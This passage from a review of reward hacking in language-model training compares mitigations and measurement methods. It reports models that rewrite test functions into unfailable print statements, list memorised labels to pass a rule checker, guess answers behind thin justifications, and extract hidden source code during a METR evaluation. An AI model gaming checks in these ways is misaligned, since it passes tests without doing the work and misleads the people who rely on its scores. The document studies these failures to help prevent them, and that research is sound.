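The penalty also reduced hacking on tasks outside the training set. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. Khalifa and colleagues do not report accuracy for these tasks, so the figures don't show whether the penalty improved it.

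### Discounting answers that look like shortcuts

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used harder programming tasks. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems. Training ran for 200 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 16 problems. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. The models could redefine the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested this.

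Hacking developed in three phases. In roughly the first 10 steps, many answers redefined the test function but still contained real checks, which the policy's own code failed. From then until about step 25, the policy mostly attempted honest solutions and rarely succeeded. It then went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail. The pattern appeared in all five random seeds for both models.

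The proposed mitigation, Advantage Modification, uses the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents its internal activity at a given point in the text. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences on topics other than coding, with one sentence describing taking a shortcut and the other describing doing the job properly. The average difference between the two sentences' hidden states, taken over 60 such pairs, gives a "shortcut direction" d. An answer with hidden state h gets the score h · d, which the method standardises within each group to give z. In the hacking runs, a randomly chosen hack scored above a randomly chosen non-hack about 97% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for directions that represented wordiness, formality or code style.

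Answers with above-average scores then lose reward before GRPO computes the advantages. Wu and Tang tested two versions, with a strength α:

additive: r′ = r − αz

multiplicative: r′ = r × [1 − α/(1 + e^(−z))]

Both apply only when z is positive. The method as described takes the hidden state from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. All 16 answers to a problem would then have the same score, and none would lose any reward. The experimenters presumably used a hidden state from the answer instead, and anyone repeating the work should check this in the code.

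Wu and Tang measured hacking with the loophole open and pass@1 on LeetCode with it closed, so a model could not raise its pass@1 by rewriting the tests. For Phi-4-mini, the multiplicative version with α = 2 cut the hack rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised pass@1 from 1.2% to 12.0%. Llama's hack rate fell from 78.9% to 15.1%, and its pass@1 rose from 1.9% to 5.1%. The newer Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B gained 8.6 and 10.5 points of pass@1 as their hack rates fell from above 75% to below 20%.

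The experiment also includes a control that Countdown-Code lacks, a run in which the policy never had access to the test function. Phi-4-mini scored 15.2% in this run, so the mitigation recovered (12.0 − 1.2)/(15.2 − 1.2), or 77%, of the accuracy lost to the loophole. For Llama, whose control run scored 6.8%, it recovered 65%. When Wu and Tang applied the same mitigation without a loophole, Phi-4-mini scored 15.0%, only 0.2 points below the control.

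### Suppression during generation and a penalty from a judge

Wu and Tang compared this method with two alternatives. *Generation-time suppression* removes the shortcut component from the hidden state while the policy generates its training answers. The *judge penalty* lowers the reward of answers that another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classifies as attempts to exploit the evaluator.

Phi-4-mini had a hack rate of 72.3% and a pass@1 of 6.1% with suppression, compared with 31.6% and 8.1% with the judge penalty. The additive version of Advantage Modification had a hack rate of 64.8% and a pass@1 of 4.2%. It hacked less than the suppression run but solved fewer problems, so a lower hack rate did not guarantee a higher pass@1, even with the same task and starting model.

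The judge penalty changes the training reward, just as Wu and Tang's own method does. It therefore doesn't fit their explanation that the two alternatives are weaker because they intervene only at inference time, when the model generates text. The size of the resulting reward is a more convincing explanation. A hack with z = 1 originally earns a reward of 3.5, while an honest program that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5 if its shortcut score is below average.

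| Version | Reward for the hack after the change |
|---|---|
| Multiplicative, α = 1 | 0.94 |
| Additive, α = 2 | 1.50 |
| Multiplicative, α = 2 | −1.62 |

Only the last version gives this hack a lower reward than an honest failure. The first would do so only if z exceeded about 1.8, and the second only if z exceeded 1.5. The measured hack rates match this. Under the multiplicative version, the rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2, where the formula reverses the reward's sign instead of discounting it. A stronger setting brought little further improvement.

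This can work even on problems for which the policy has no correct answer, where the penalties in Countdown-Code could not change the advantages. However, z is relative to the group, so if all 16 answers are hacks, those with below-average shortcut scores keep the full 3.5 points and the update favours them. Over a longer run, a policy might learn to write hacks that score low on the shortcut direction.

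The size of the gains is hard to interpret because the results include no scores for the starting models. Without those, we can't tell whether the treated policies learnt to program better or only lost less of what they already knew. Wu and Tang chose α = 2 using Phi-4-mini's hack rate and LeetCode accuracy, which may slightly inflate that model's result. They used the same value for the other three models without retuning it and found the same pattern.

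### How accurate a detector has to be

A penalty depends on finding the hacks. Suppose a detector catches a share c of them and subtracts P from the reward of each. Under Wu and Tang's scoring, a hack then earns 3.5 − cP on average. To fall below the 0.5 points for an honest failure, P has to be larger than 3/c. A perfect detector needs a penalty of just over 3, which cancels the points for passing the tests. One that catches 80% of hacks needs more than 3.75, and one that catches half needs more than 6. (These detection rates are invented, as Wu and Tang do not report the error rates of their judge.)

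Larger penalties do more harm when the detector wrongly flags a correct solution. If it flags 20% of correct solutions, a penalty of 3.75 lowers their average reward from 3.5 to 2.75. The incentive to solve problems remains but is weaker, and the policy gets conflicting signals about the same code. The detection rate can also fall during training, because hacks that escape the detector get the highest reward. A penalty that was large enough at the start may become too small.

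Developers can also *screen* flagged answers, leaving them out of the update. Suppose a group has eight hacks that earn 1 and eight failures that earn 0, and the detector misses one hack. If the seven flagged hacks are penalized to 0, the missed hack has an advantage of +3.87 and the flagged ones have −0.26 each, so the eight hacks total +2.07. With screening, only the missed hack and the eight failures remain, and the missed hack's advantage is +2.83, with no flagged hacks to offset it. Both methods still reinforce hacking in this group because the missed hack is the only answer that earns anything, but screening reinforces it more. However, if the detector wrongly flags a correct answer, screening only drops it, whereas a penalty can discourage it.

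### Format penalties on medical questions

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, studied a milder form of hacking. The task was to answer multiple-choice medical questions by reasoning inside one pair of tags and then giving the answer inside another. A policy "hacked" if it announced the answer in the reasoning section without real reasoning, or wrote its reasoning outside the tags. The reward was

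total = correctness − 0.5 × (early-answer penalty) − 0.3 × (structure penalty)

The early-answer penalty measures how closely the reasoning resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". The structure penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning section. A correct answer given too early still scores at least 0.5 if the structure is right, while a wrong answer in the proper format scores zero.

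The experimenters used the penalties in training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 questions from MedQA, a dataset based on medical licensing exams. Control runs used the same kind of training without the penalties. On 200 other MedQA questions, the penalties lowered Qwen's violation rate from 23% to 5%, and its accuracy rose from 34% to 40%. Llama's violation rate fell from 11% to 6%, and its accuracy rose from 41% to 42%.

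Each test had only 200 questions, so some of these changes could be chance. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% intervals are 18 ± 7 points for the fall in Qwen's violations, 6 ± 9 points for its gain in accuracy, and 5 ± 5 points for the fall in Llama's violations. The last two could be chance. On health questions from MMLU-Pro, which neither model had trained on, Qwen's violations fell from 45% to 20% while its accuracy stayed at 19%. Llama's violations rose from 32% to 36% and its accuracy fell from 20% to 15%, but both changes are within the margin of error.

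The evaluation detects violations with the same phrase list and word count that supplied the penalties, so it would miss violations by a policy that learnt to announce its answer in phrases not on the list. Fifteen people also compared outputs, and they preferred the treated Llama model's responses more than five times as often as the original model's. But the original model was untrained, so the comparison doesn't show what the penalties added to the training.

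Second, measured accuracy seems to depend on format. Before training, Qwen answered only 10% of the four-option MedQA questions correctly, while random guessing would give 25%. It also broke the format on 60% of them. The most likely explanation is that the grader could not find an answer in many of its responses and marked them wrong. Some of Qwen's later gain may therefore come from answers the grader could now find.

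### Corrections for random errors

For a verifier whose mistakes are random, there is no hack to remove, and a mitigation has to be judged on accuracy alone. Cai and colleagues propose a *forward correction* for this case, in addition to the rescaled reward described earlier. It replaces the usual advantage with a fixed weight of 1 − t for an accepted answer and −t for a rejected one, where t is the verifier's true-positive rate. The average weights are then

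correct answers: t(1 − t) − (1 − t)t = 0

wrong answers: f(1 − t) − (1 − f)t = f − t = −J

On average, the update leaves correct answers alone and pushes wrong ones down, so it points in the same direction as the update from a perfect verifier. Unlike the rescaled reward, this correction requires an estimate of t but not of f. Cai and colleagues estimate t during training by sending a random sample of the rejected answers to a small language model. In an invented example, a rule accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and the model overturns 15 of 100 sampled rejections. By that estimate, 60 of the 400 rejected answers were correct, so the rule missed 60 of 660 correct answers and t is about 0.91.

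The experiments tested both corrections on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and six maths benchmarks, averaging over five seeds. Both corrections gave higher accuracy than uncorrected training and came close to the accuracy of training with clean rewards. The forward correction was more stable under heavy noise.

Neither correction is likely to protect against a trick that the verifier always accepts. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the average weight is 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for ordinary wrong ones, but +0.2 for the trick, so the policy would learn to prefer the trick to the correct answer. The estimate of t would also drift upwards, because it counts every answer accepted by the rule as correct. Cai and colleagues report that their corrections still worked when the errors depended on the answer, but their theory covers such errors only on average, and a hack spreads because the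 verifier accepts it more often than the average wrong answer.

Repairing the verifier's false negatives can improve accuracy without changing the amount of hacking. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the final score was 54.46 with the repair and 51.82 without it.

The survey also describes the reverse case, in which a richer reward reduced accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model as the reward for the whole answer. The reward and accuracy diverged, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. When such a score counts for every answer, a wrong solution with polished steps can score higher than a correct one. If the developer uses the score only for groups in which no answer matches the answer key, it can't rank a wrong solution above a matching answer to the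 same problem. However, it could still teach the policy to write polished but wrong solutions to the hardest problems.

### Do correct answers have to earn reward?

In Countdown-Code, a correct answer earned the full reward in every run, including the one in which the true reward fell to zero. So a plausible explanation for the mixed results, that suppressing a hack helps only if correct answers still earn reward, fails there if taken literally.

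A narrower version fits better. The policy has to produce some correct answers during training, and those answers have to earn more reward than its other answers. Penalties met both conditions. Filtering did too, because the policy produced few hacks that could compete with correct answers. Inoculation prompting failed the second condition because nearly every training answer earned the same reward through the loophole. The two methods in *Right in the Right Way* that ignored the verifier's reward also failed the second condition, and they reduced hacking without meaningfully improving accuracy.

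Wu and Tang tested part of this idea directly by limiting how many correct answers, out of 256 answers per step, could influence each update. They tried limits from 50 down to 10, and the lower the limit, the sooner the policy returned to hacking. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini solved enough of them that it never returned to hacking, while Llama solved fewer and did return.

This is good evidence that a shortage of rewarded correct answers drives policies towards hacking. But none of these runs used a mitigation, so they don't show that the same shortage would stop one from improving accuracy. A direct test would train with and without the mitigation at several limits on correct answers. If the shortage does hold back accuracy gains, the mitigation should reduce hacking at every limit but raise accuracy much less when the limit is low.

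The strict prompt is an exception, because under it a policy that had solved some problems early in training stopped solving any. In the medical experiment, a "hacked" response can contain the right answer, so a policy can fix the format without changing its accuracy. A large gain in accuracy is more likely when hacks replace solutions the policy could have found, as in Wu and Tang's runs. The gain also depends on the rest of the reward being sound. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, a stronger judge reduced exploitation, but the rubric still rewarded long and inaccurate answers.

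### The results side by side

The table includes only experiments that measured hacking and correctness for the same policies. Hack rates can't be compared between experiments because the definition of a hack differs in each. Most of the Countdown-Code figures are approximate. "No loophole" marks a control run rather than a mitigation.

| Experiment | Model and test | Mitigation | Hack rate | Correct answers |
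|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown-Code | None | 96.3% | Collapsed |
| | | Strict prompt | Below 20% | 0% |
| | | Milder prompt | Below 20% | About 40% |
| | | Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Fell, then partly recovered |
| | | Penalty for hacks | Below 20% | Recovered and kept rising |
| | | Filtered fine-tuning data | Near 0% | About 78% |
| Wu and Tang | Phi-4-mini, LeetCode | None | 99.9% | 1.2% |
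| | | Generation-time suppression | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| | | Additive modification | 64.8% | 4.2% |
| | | Judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| | | Multiplicative modification | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| | | No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B, LeetCode | None | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| | | Generation-time suppression | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| | | Additive modification | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| | | Judge penalty | 23.6% | 4.3% |
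| | | Multiplicative modification | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| | | No loophole | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| | Qwen3-4B, LeetCode | None | 79.0% | 11.5% |
| | | Multiplicative modification | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| | Qwen3-8B, LeetCode | None | 75.2% | 14.0% |
| | | Multiplicative modification | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Tarek and Beheshti | Llama-3.2-3B, MedQA | None | 11% | 41% |
| | | Format penalties | 6% | 42% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU-Pro health | None | 32% | 20% |
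| | | Format penalties | 36% | 15% |
| | Qwen2.5-3B, MedQA | None | 23% | 34% |
| | | Format penalties | 5% | 40% |
| | Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro health | None | 45% | 19% |
| | | Format penalties | 20% | 19% |

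## What each number hides, and what to report

Developers often cite a single number as evidence that a mitigation works: the training reward, the hack rate, the verifier's score on a benchmark or the policy's accuracy. Any of these can improve while the policy gets worse at what its users need.

### Reward, hack rate and verifier accuracy

If nothing is known about the verifier, a training reward of 0.70 is compatible with any accuracy. Suppose audits have put t between 0.85 and 0.95 and f between 0.05 and 0.40 (invented ranges). Solving R = f + Jq at the extremes still gives an accuracy from 55% to 81%, and most mitigations have a smaller effect than that 26-point range.

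Gupta and Joshi cite an extreme case, a run that used the policy's own majority vote as the verifier. An answer earned reward if it matched the policy's most common answer to the same problem, so a policy that always wrote the same wrong answer would earn full reward. The accuracy of the training answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

The hack rate has the opposite weakness, since failing every problem brings it down to zero. The denominator can even reverse a comparison, as these invented counts show:

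| Per 1,000 outputs | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 50 |
| Hacks | 200 | 50 |
| Plain failures | 500 | 900 |
| Hacks as a share of all outputs | 20% | 5% |
| Hacks as a share of rewarded outputs | 40% | 50% |
| Hacks as a share of outputs that are not correct | 29% | 5% |

The mitigation either cut hacking by three quarters or raised it by 10 points, depending on the denominator. The share of all outputs shows how often a hack will turn up. The share of rewarded outputs shows how far to trust a passing score, and the last row shows how often the policy hacks when it doesn't solve the problem. Publishing the three counts lets readers compute whichever share they need. Percentages in a breakdown of tricks also depend on the denominator. Khalifa and colleagues report that one Countdown-Code policy changed the target in 100% of cases, but that is 100% of its hacks, and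 its hack rate was about 60%.

The detector's errors also distort the hack rate. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 60% of hacks and wrongly flags 15% of other outputs. If a mitigation cuts the true hack rate from 40% to 5%, the measured rate falls only from 33% to 17%. If the mitigation instead teaches the policy to disguise its hacks, so the detector catches only 30% of them, the measured rate falls from 33% to 21% even though the policy hacks as often as before. An evaluator with only the measured rates would call both results a moderate success.

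A verifier's benchmark score is also a poor guide to the quality of the trained policy, as the earlier comparisons of static tests with training runs showed. Gupta and Joshi mention a process reward model that withstood automated attacks but was hacked in training, and a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies.

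### Correct answers reached by a shortcut

Final-answer accuracy from a sound reference grader is the best single number of the four, but a policy can reach a correct answer without the reasoning the problem was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls this *solution hacking* and looks for it in eleven existing models' answers to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

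In a physics problem about the shape of a hanging elastic rope, the model got stuck on the tension analysis, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification. In a chemistry problem about identifying a thallium salt, it remembered thallium sulfate and checked that the metal made up 81% of the mass, but never computed the percentage for other salts. But trying candidates is not always a hack. Ren and colleagues accept a solution that first derives an equation from the data, then uses it to test iron and rule out the alternatives.

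To measure how common such shortcuts are, the researchers had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions without seeing an automatic auditor's verdicts. The experts found shortcuts in 35.2%. The researchers then built a detector in which three language models vote on whether to flag each solution, without seeing the reference answer. If one of the three wrote the solution, it doesn't vote, and the other two must agree to flag it.

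The detector agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. This agreement is modest, since labeling every solution clean would have matched the experts on about 65%.

The detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Among correct answers to the competition and exam problems, the share it flagged ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%, depending on the model. These four models show how the denominator changes the comparison:

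| Model | Accuracy | Flagged, of all answers | Flagged, of correct answers | Correct and flagged, of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 4.4% |

GPT-4.1 took shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5, but its shortcuts raised its score less than half as much because most of them led to wrong answers.

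Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds because the detector missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. But with the error rates above, a measured rate would be too high whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions contain a shortcut. The 17% false-positive rate is probably too high for ordinary solutions, since the experts' sample deliberately included many that the earlier auditor had flagged. Correcting for this sampling raised that auditor's rates in all three subjects, in physics from about 13% to 22%. The overall rates may well be too low, but this evidence doesn't show that each model's rate is a lower bound.

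Final-answer grading was also lenient. It accepted numerical answers within 5% of the reference, so some of the "correct" shortcuts may have produced wrong answers.

### Forbidding the shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tested prompts that forbade shortcuts and let the model decline a problem it couldn't solve rigorously. The strictest prompt required the model to name its method in advance and mark any step it had guessed. Three strong models answered the same hard problems with each prompt.

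| Prompt | Accuracy | Flagged | Correct and not flagged | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Mild, allows justified enumeration | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

The strictest prompt lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. But the share of answers that were both correct and free of detected shortcuts fell by only 3.4 points, and it hardly changed under the mild prompt. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

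This is plausible, although a stable average can combine gains and losses. In physics, the strictest prompt lowered the share of correct, unflagged answers from 26.7% to 20.9%, partly because the models declined problems they could have solved. On competition maths, a different prompt raised that share from 51.9% to 56.2%. The researchers built the prompts and the detector from the same expert labels, so the prompts may have led models to write solutions that merely look more rigorous to the detector.

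These experiments involved no training, but the same can happen with a training mitigation. One that discourages guessing may lower accuracy even if the policy derives as many answers as before, and one that encourages guessing may raise accuracy without improving reasoning.

### A list in place of a rule

Some shortcuts show up only when the problem changes. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for the rule that separates them, such as that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. The checker applied the submitted rule to the same trains and compared the resulting labels with the true ones.

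Some models instead listed the answers: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. Others wrote what looked like a rule but named individual cars. Both pass the check but can't classify a new train.

Helff and colleagues detected these lists by renaming every train and car and running the check again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of old names fails. On the 250 hardest tasks, renaming reversed the order of three OpenAI models:

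| Model | Passed the original check | Also passed after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 68% | 44% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77% | 3% |

More reasoning effort led GPT-5 mini to find both more real rules and more shortcuts. On the hardest tasks, its accuracy after renaming rose from 8% at low effort to 44% at high effort, while the number of shortcuts it found across all 1,000 tasks rose from 0 to 83.

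All the models that took shortcuts had been trained with verifiable rewards, as far as outsiders can tell in OpenAI's case. But two OLMo models trained this way took no shortcuts. The models trained without verifiable rewards also took none, though only about half of the outputs from one of those families, Ministral, had valid syntax.

A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and one with the renamed check. In the first run, the rewards under the two checks separated about halfway through and differed by about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

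The closed gap shows that the second policy did not learn to list labels. An evaluator has to compare the two policies under the renamed check to find out whether the second also learnt to find more rules. Renaming would not detect a policy that memorised each train's features with one clause per train, for example "eastbound if it has a red car and three wheels, or a short blue car". Testing the rule on new trains would detect this.

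### When only the answer matters

Whether a shortcut counts as an error depends on what the developer intends to reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a choice, because a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive only if the developer wants valid reasoning.

One of Ren and colleagues' examples supports the opposing case. A problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes that multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until a product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because it replaces the intended number theory with a search. But every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves that the answer is right, and a user who wanted the factors has no reason to complain.

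The same holds wherever the user can check the answer completely, as with a counterexample or a timetable that must satisfy fixed constraints. It also holds for factual questions, where recall is the intended method. Ren and colleagues advise against applying their audit to such questions.

The method matters when the user can't check the answer and has to rely on the argument for it. It also matters if the output has to work on new cases, as a rule for classifying trains does, or if the solutions will be used to teach students or train another model. A claim that a mitigation improved reasoning needs evidence about the reasoning, even if users need only the answer.

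Average accuracy can hide losses even where only answers matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of self-generated rewards in which three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and newly learnt 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose. Pass@1 can hold up in this way when a policy solves its remaining problems more reliably. Training can also damage performance on other tasks. When Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with noisy rewards and no correction, its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

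### Three ways to count a cheat

If a policy cheats during the evaluation, its measured accuracy depends on how the evaluator counts the attempts in which it cheated. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, faced this choice with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

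| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Counting cheats as failures may understate what the model could do if it had to solve the task without cheating, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The amount of cheating may also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the task.

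How the evaluator counts cheats can reverse a mitigation's apparent effect. In an invented example, an untreated policy solves 50 of 100 problems, cheats on 20 and fails 30, while the treated policy solves 55, cheats on 2 and fails 43. Accuracy rises 5 points if cheats count as failures, falls about 6 points if the evaluator excludes them (from 62.5% to 56%), and falls 13 points if they count as successes (from 70% to 57%). Counting cheats as failures is the sensible default for measuring completed work. To measure ability, it is better to close the loophole and run the test again, as Wu and Tang did.

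### Reading the three numbers together

With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, and hacks defined as wrong answers that earn reward, the numbers have to balance:

change in reward = change in accuracy + change in detected hacks + change in other wrong answers accepted − change in correct answers rejected

Each term is a share of all outputs, and the same verifier has to score both policies. For example, if detected hacks fall by 10 points while reward and accuracy stay flat, those 10 points must have been offset by an increase in hacks that the detector misses or by the verifier rejecting fewer correct answers.

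The table covers every combination of changes from the untreated policy to the treated one. "Flat" means the interval is narrow and close to zero.

| Reward | Hack rate | Accuracy | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Up | The policy solves more problems and hacks less | Repeat with more seeds and audit the methods |
| Flat or down | Down | Up | Correct answers have replaced some hacks, but the lost unearned reward hides the gain | Split the difference in reward into its parts |
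| Any | Flat | Up | The gain has another cause | Compare with the control runs |
| Any | Up | Up | The policy solves more and also hacks more, or the detector flags honest answers | Read the flagged outputs |
| Up or flat | Down | Flat | A hack the detector misses, or fewer correct answers rejected | Read accepted answers that the reference grader rejects |
| Down | Down | Flat | Hacks have become plain failures | See whether any correct answers earned reward in training |
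| Up | Flat | Flat | A hack the detector misses, or a better answer format | Measure t and f for both policies |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | No effect | Check that the untreated policy hacks at all |
| Down | Flat | Flat | The verifier rejects more correct answers, or accepts fewer wrong ones | Measure t and f for both policies |
| Any | Up | Flat | The mitigation encourages hacking, or the detector flags honest answers | Read the flagged outputs |
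| Up or flat | Up | Down | Hacks have replaced correct answers | Compare earlier checkpoints |
| Up or flat | Flat or down | Down | A hack the detector misses has replaced correct answers | Read accepted answers that the reference grader rejects |
| Down | Down | Down | The mitigation suppresses honest solutions too | Test with the ordinary prompt and count refusals |
| Down | Flat or up | Down | Training has damaged the policy | Inspect the training settings and other seeds |

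A mitigation that reduces hacking without changing accuracy can still be a success if the main goal is a trustworthy grader. Gupta and Joshi cite work on graders for software agents in which closing loopholes cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success unchanged.

### A minimum report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies of verifier errors. The list below adapts it to mitigations and adds items on reward, hacking and method.

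| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Starting, untreated and treated policies under one named reference grader, with an interval for the difference and the number of seeds |
| Reward | Both trained policies under both the old and the new verifier |
| Verifier | Version, answer-extraction settings, output limit and the share of responses it couldn't judge |
| Verifier errors | t and f on each policy's own outputs at the start and end of training |
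| Hacking | Counts of correct answers, hacks and failures, the detector's error rates and the treatment of cheats during evaluation |
| Training | Final and best checkpoints, and pass@n beside pass@1 |
| Controls | Random-reward and format-reward runs, a second model family, and problems newer than the models |
| Breakdown | Problems gained and lost, and results by category |
| Method | The share of correct answers reached by a shortcut, if the claim is about reasoning |
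| Release | The graders' verdicts and the code |

Much of this goes beyond common practice. According to Gupta and Joshi, papers rarely describe a verifier in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors, and nearly all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs rather than from a policy in training. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Several central results come from a single seed or a single policy-judge pair. Under the protocol, researchers should also avoid treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign of healthy training.

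An evaluator with a small budget should at least save every test output from all three policies. Other people can then regrade the answers, recount the hacks and audit the methods, but adding missing seeds or control runs requires new training.

### One claim, step by step

Suppose a developer announces that its mitigation raises reward by 8 points and halves hacking. (The figures in this example are invented.) We can't conclude anything about accuracy from this, because the 8 points might come from a change in scoring, and the developer gives no denominator for the hack rate.

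The developer then reports that the logged reward was 0.60 in the untreated run and 0.68 in the treated run, which used a new verifier. Hacks fell from 20% to 10% of rewarded outputs. Because more outputs were rewarded in the treated run, hacks per 1,000 outputs fell from 120 to 68, or by 43% rather than half. If the detector works equally well on both policies, the treated policy uses the known hacks less often.

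Next, the new verifier scores the untreated policy's saved answers and gives them 0.65, so 5 of the 8 points come from the new scoring and only 3 from a difference between the policies. Detected hacks fell by 5.2 points while reward rose by 3, so the remaining terms in the balance must add up to +8.2 points. All of that could be improved accuracy.

The reference grader finds that accuracy rose by only 3 points, and an audit of the verifier's errors accounts for the rest:

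| Per 1,000 outputs, new verifier | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 530 |
| Correct but rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Detected hacks | 120 | 68 |
| Other wrong answers accepted | 40 | 92 |
| Accepted in total | 650 | 680 |

The new verifier accepts 160 wrong answers from each policy. The detector flags fewer of these as hacks for the treated policy, but the number it doesn't flag rises by the same amount, so "halves hacking" is misleading. The developer should read the treated policy's 92 unflagged wrong answers to see whether they share a new hack.

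A report should still give a confidence interval for the gain in accuracy. Suppose that on 1,000 shared problems, the treated policy solves 110 that the untreated one misses, and the untreated policy solves 80 that the treated one misses. The gain is 3.0 points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.7), so this treated policy is probably better than this untreated one. With eight seeds per arm, the average gain is 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.1), and no control run gains as much. The developer can now claim that the mitigation improves accuracy on this kind of problem by a few points.

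Finally, experts audit the correct answers from the original pair of policies. They find shortcuts in 12% of the untreated policy's correct answers and 17% of the treated policy's. Correct answers without a shortcut therefore make up 44% of the untreated policy's outputs (0.50 × 0.88) and 44% of the treated policy's (0.53 × 0.83). Users who need only the answer still benefit from the mitigation, but the developer has no evidence that it improved the policy's reasoning.
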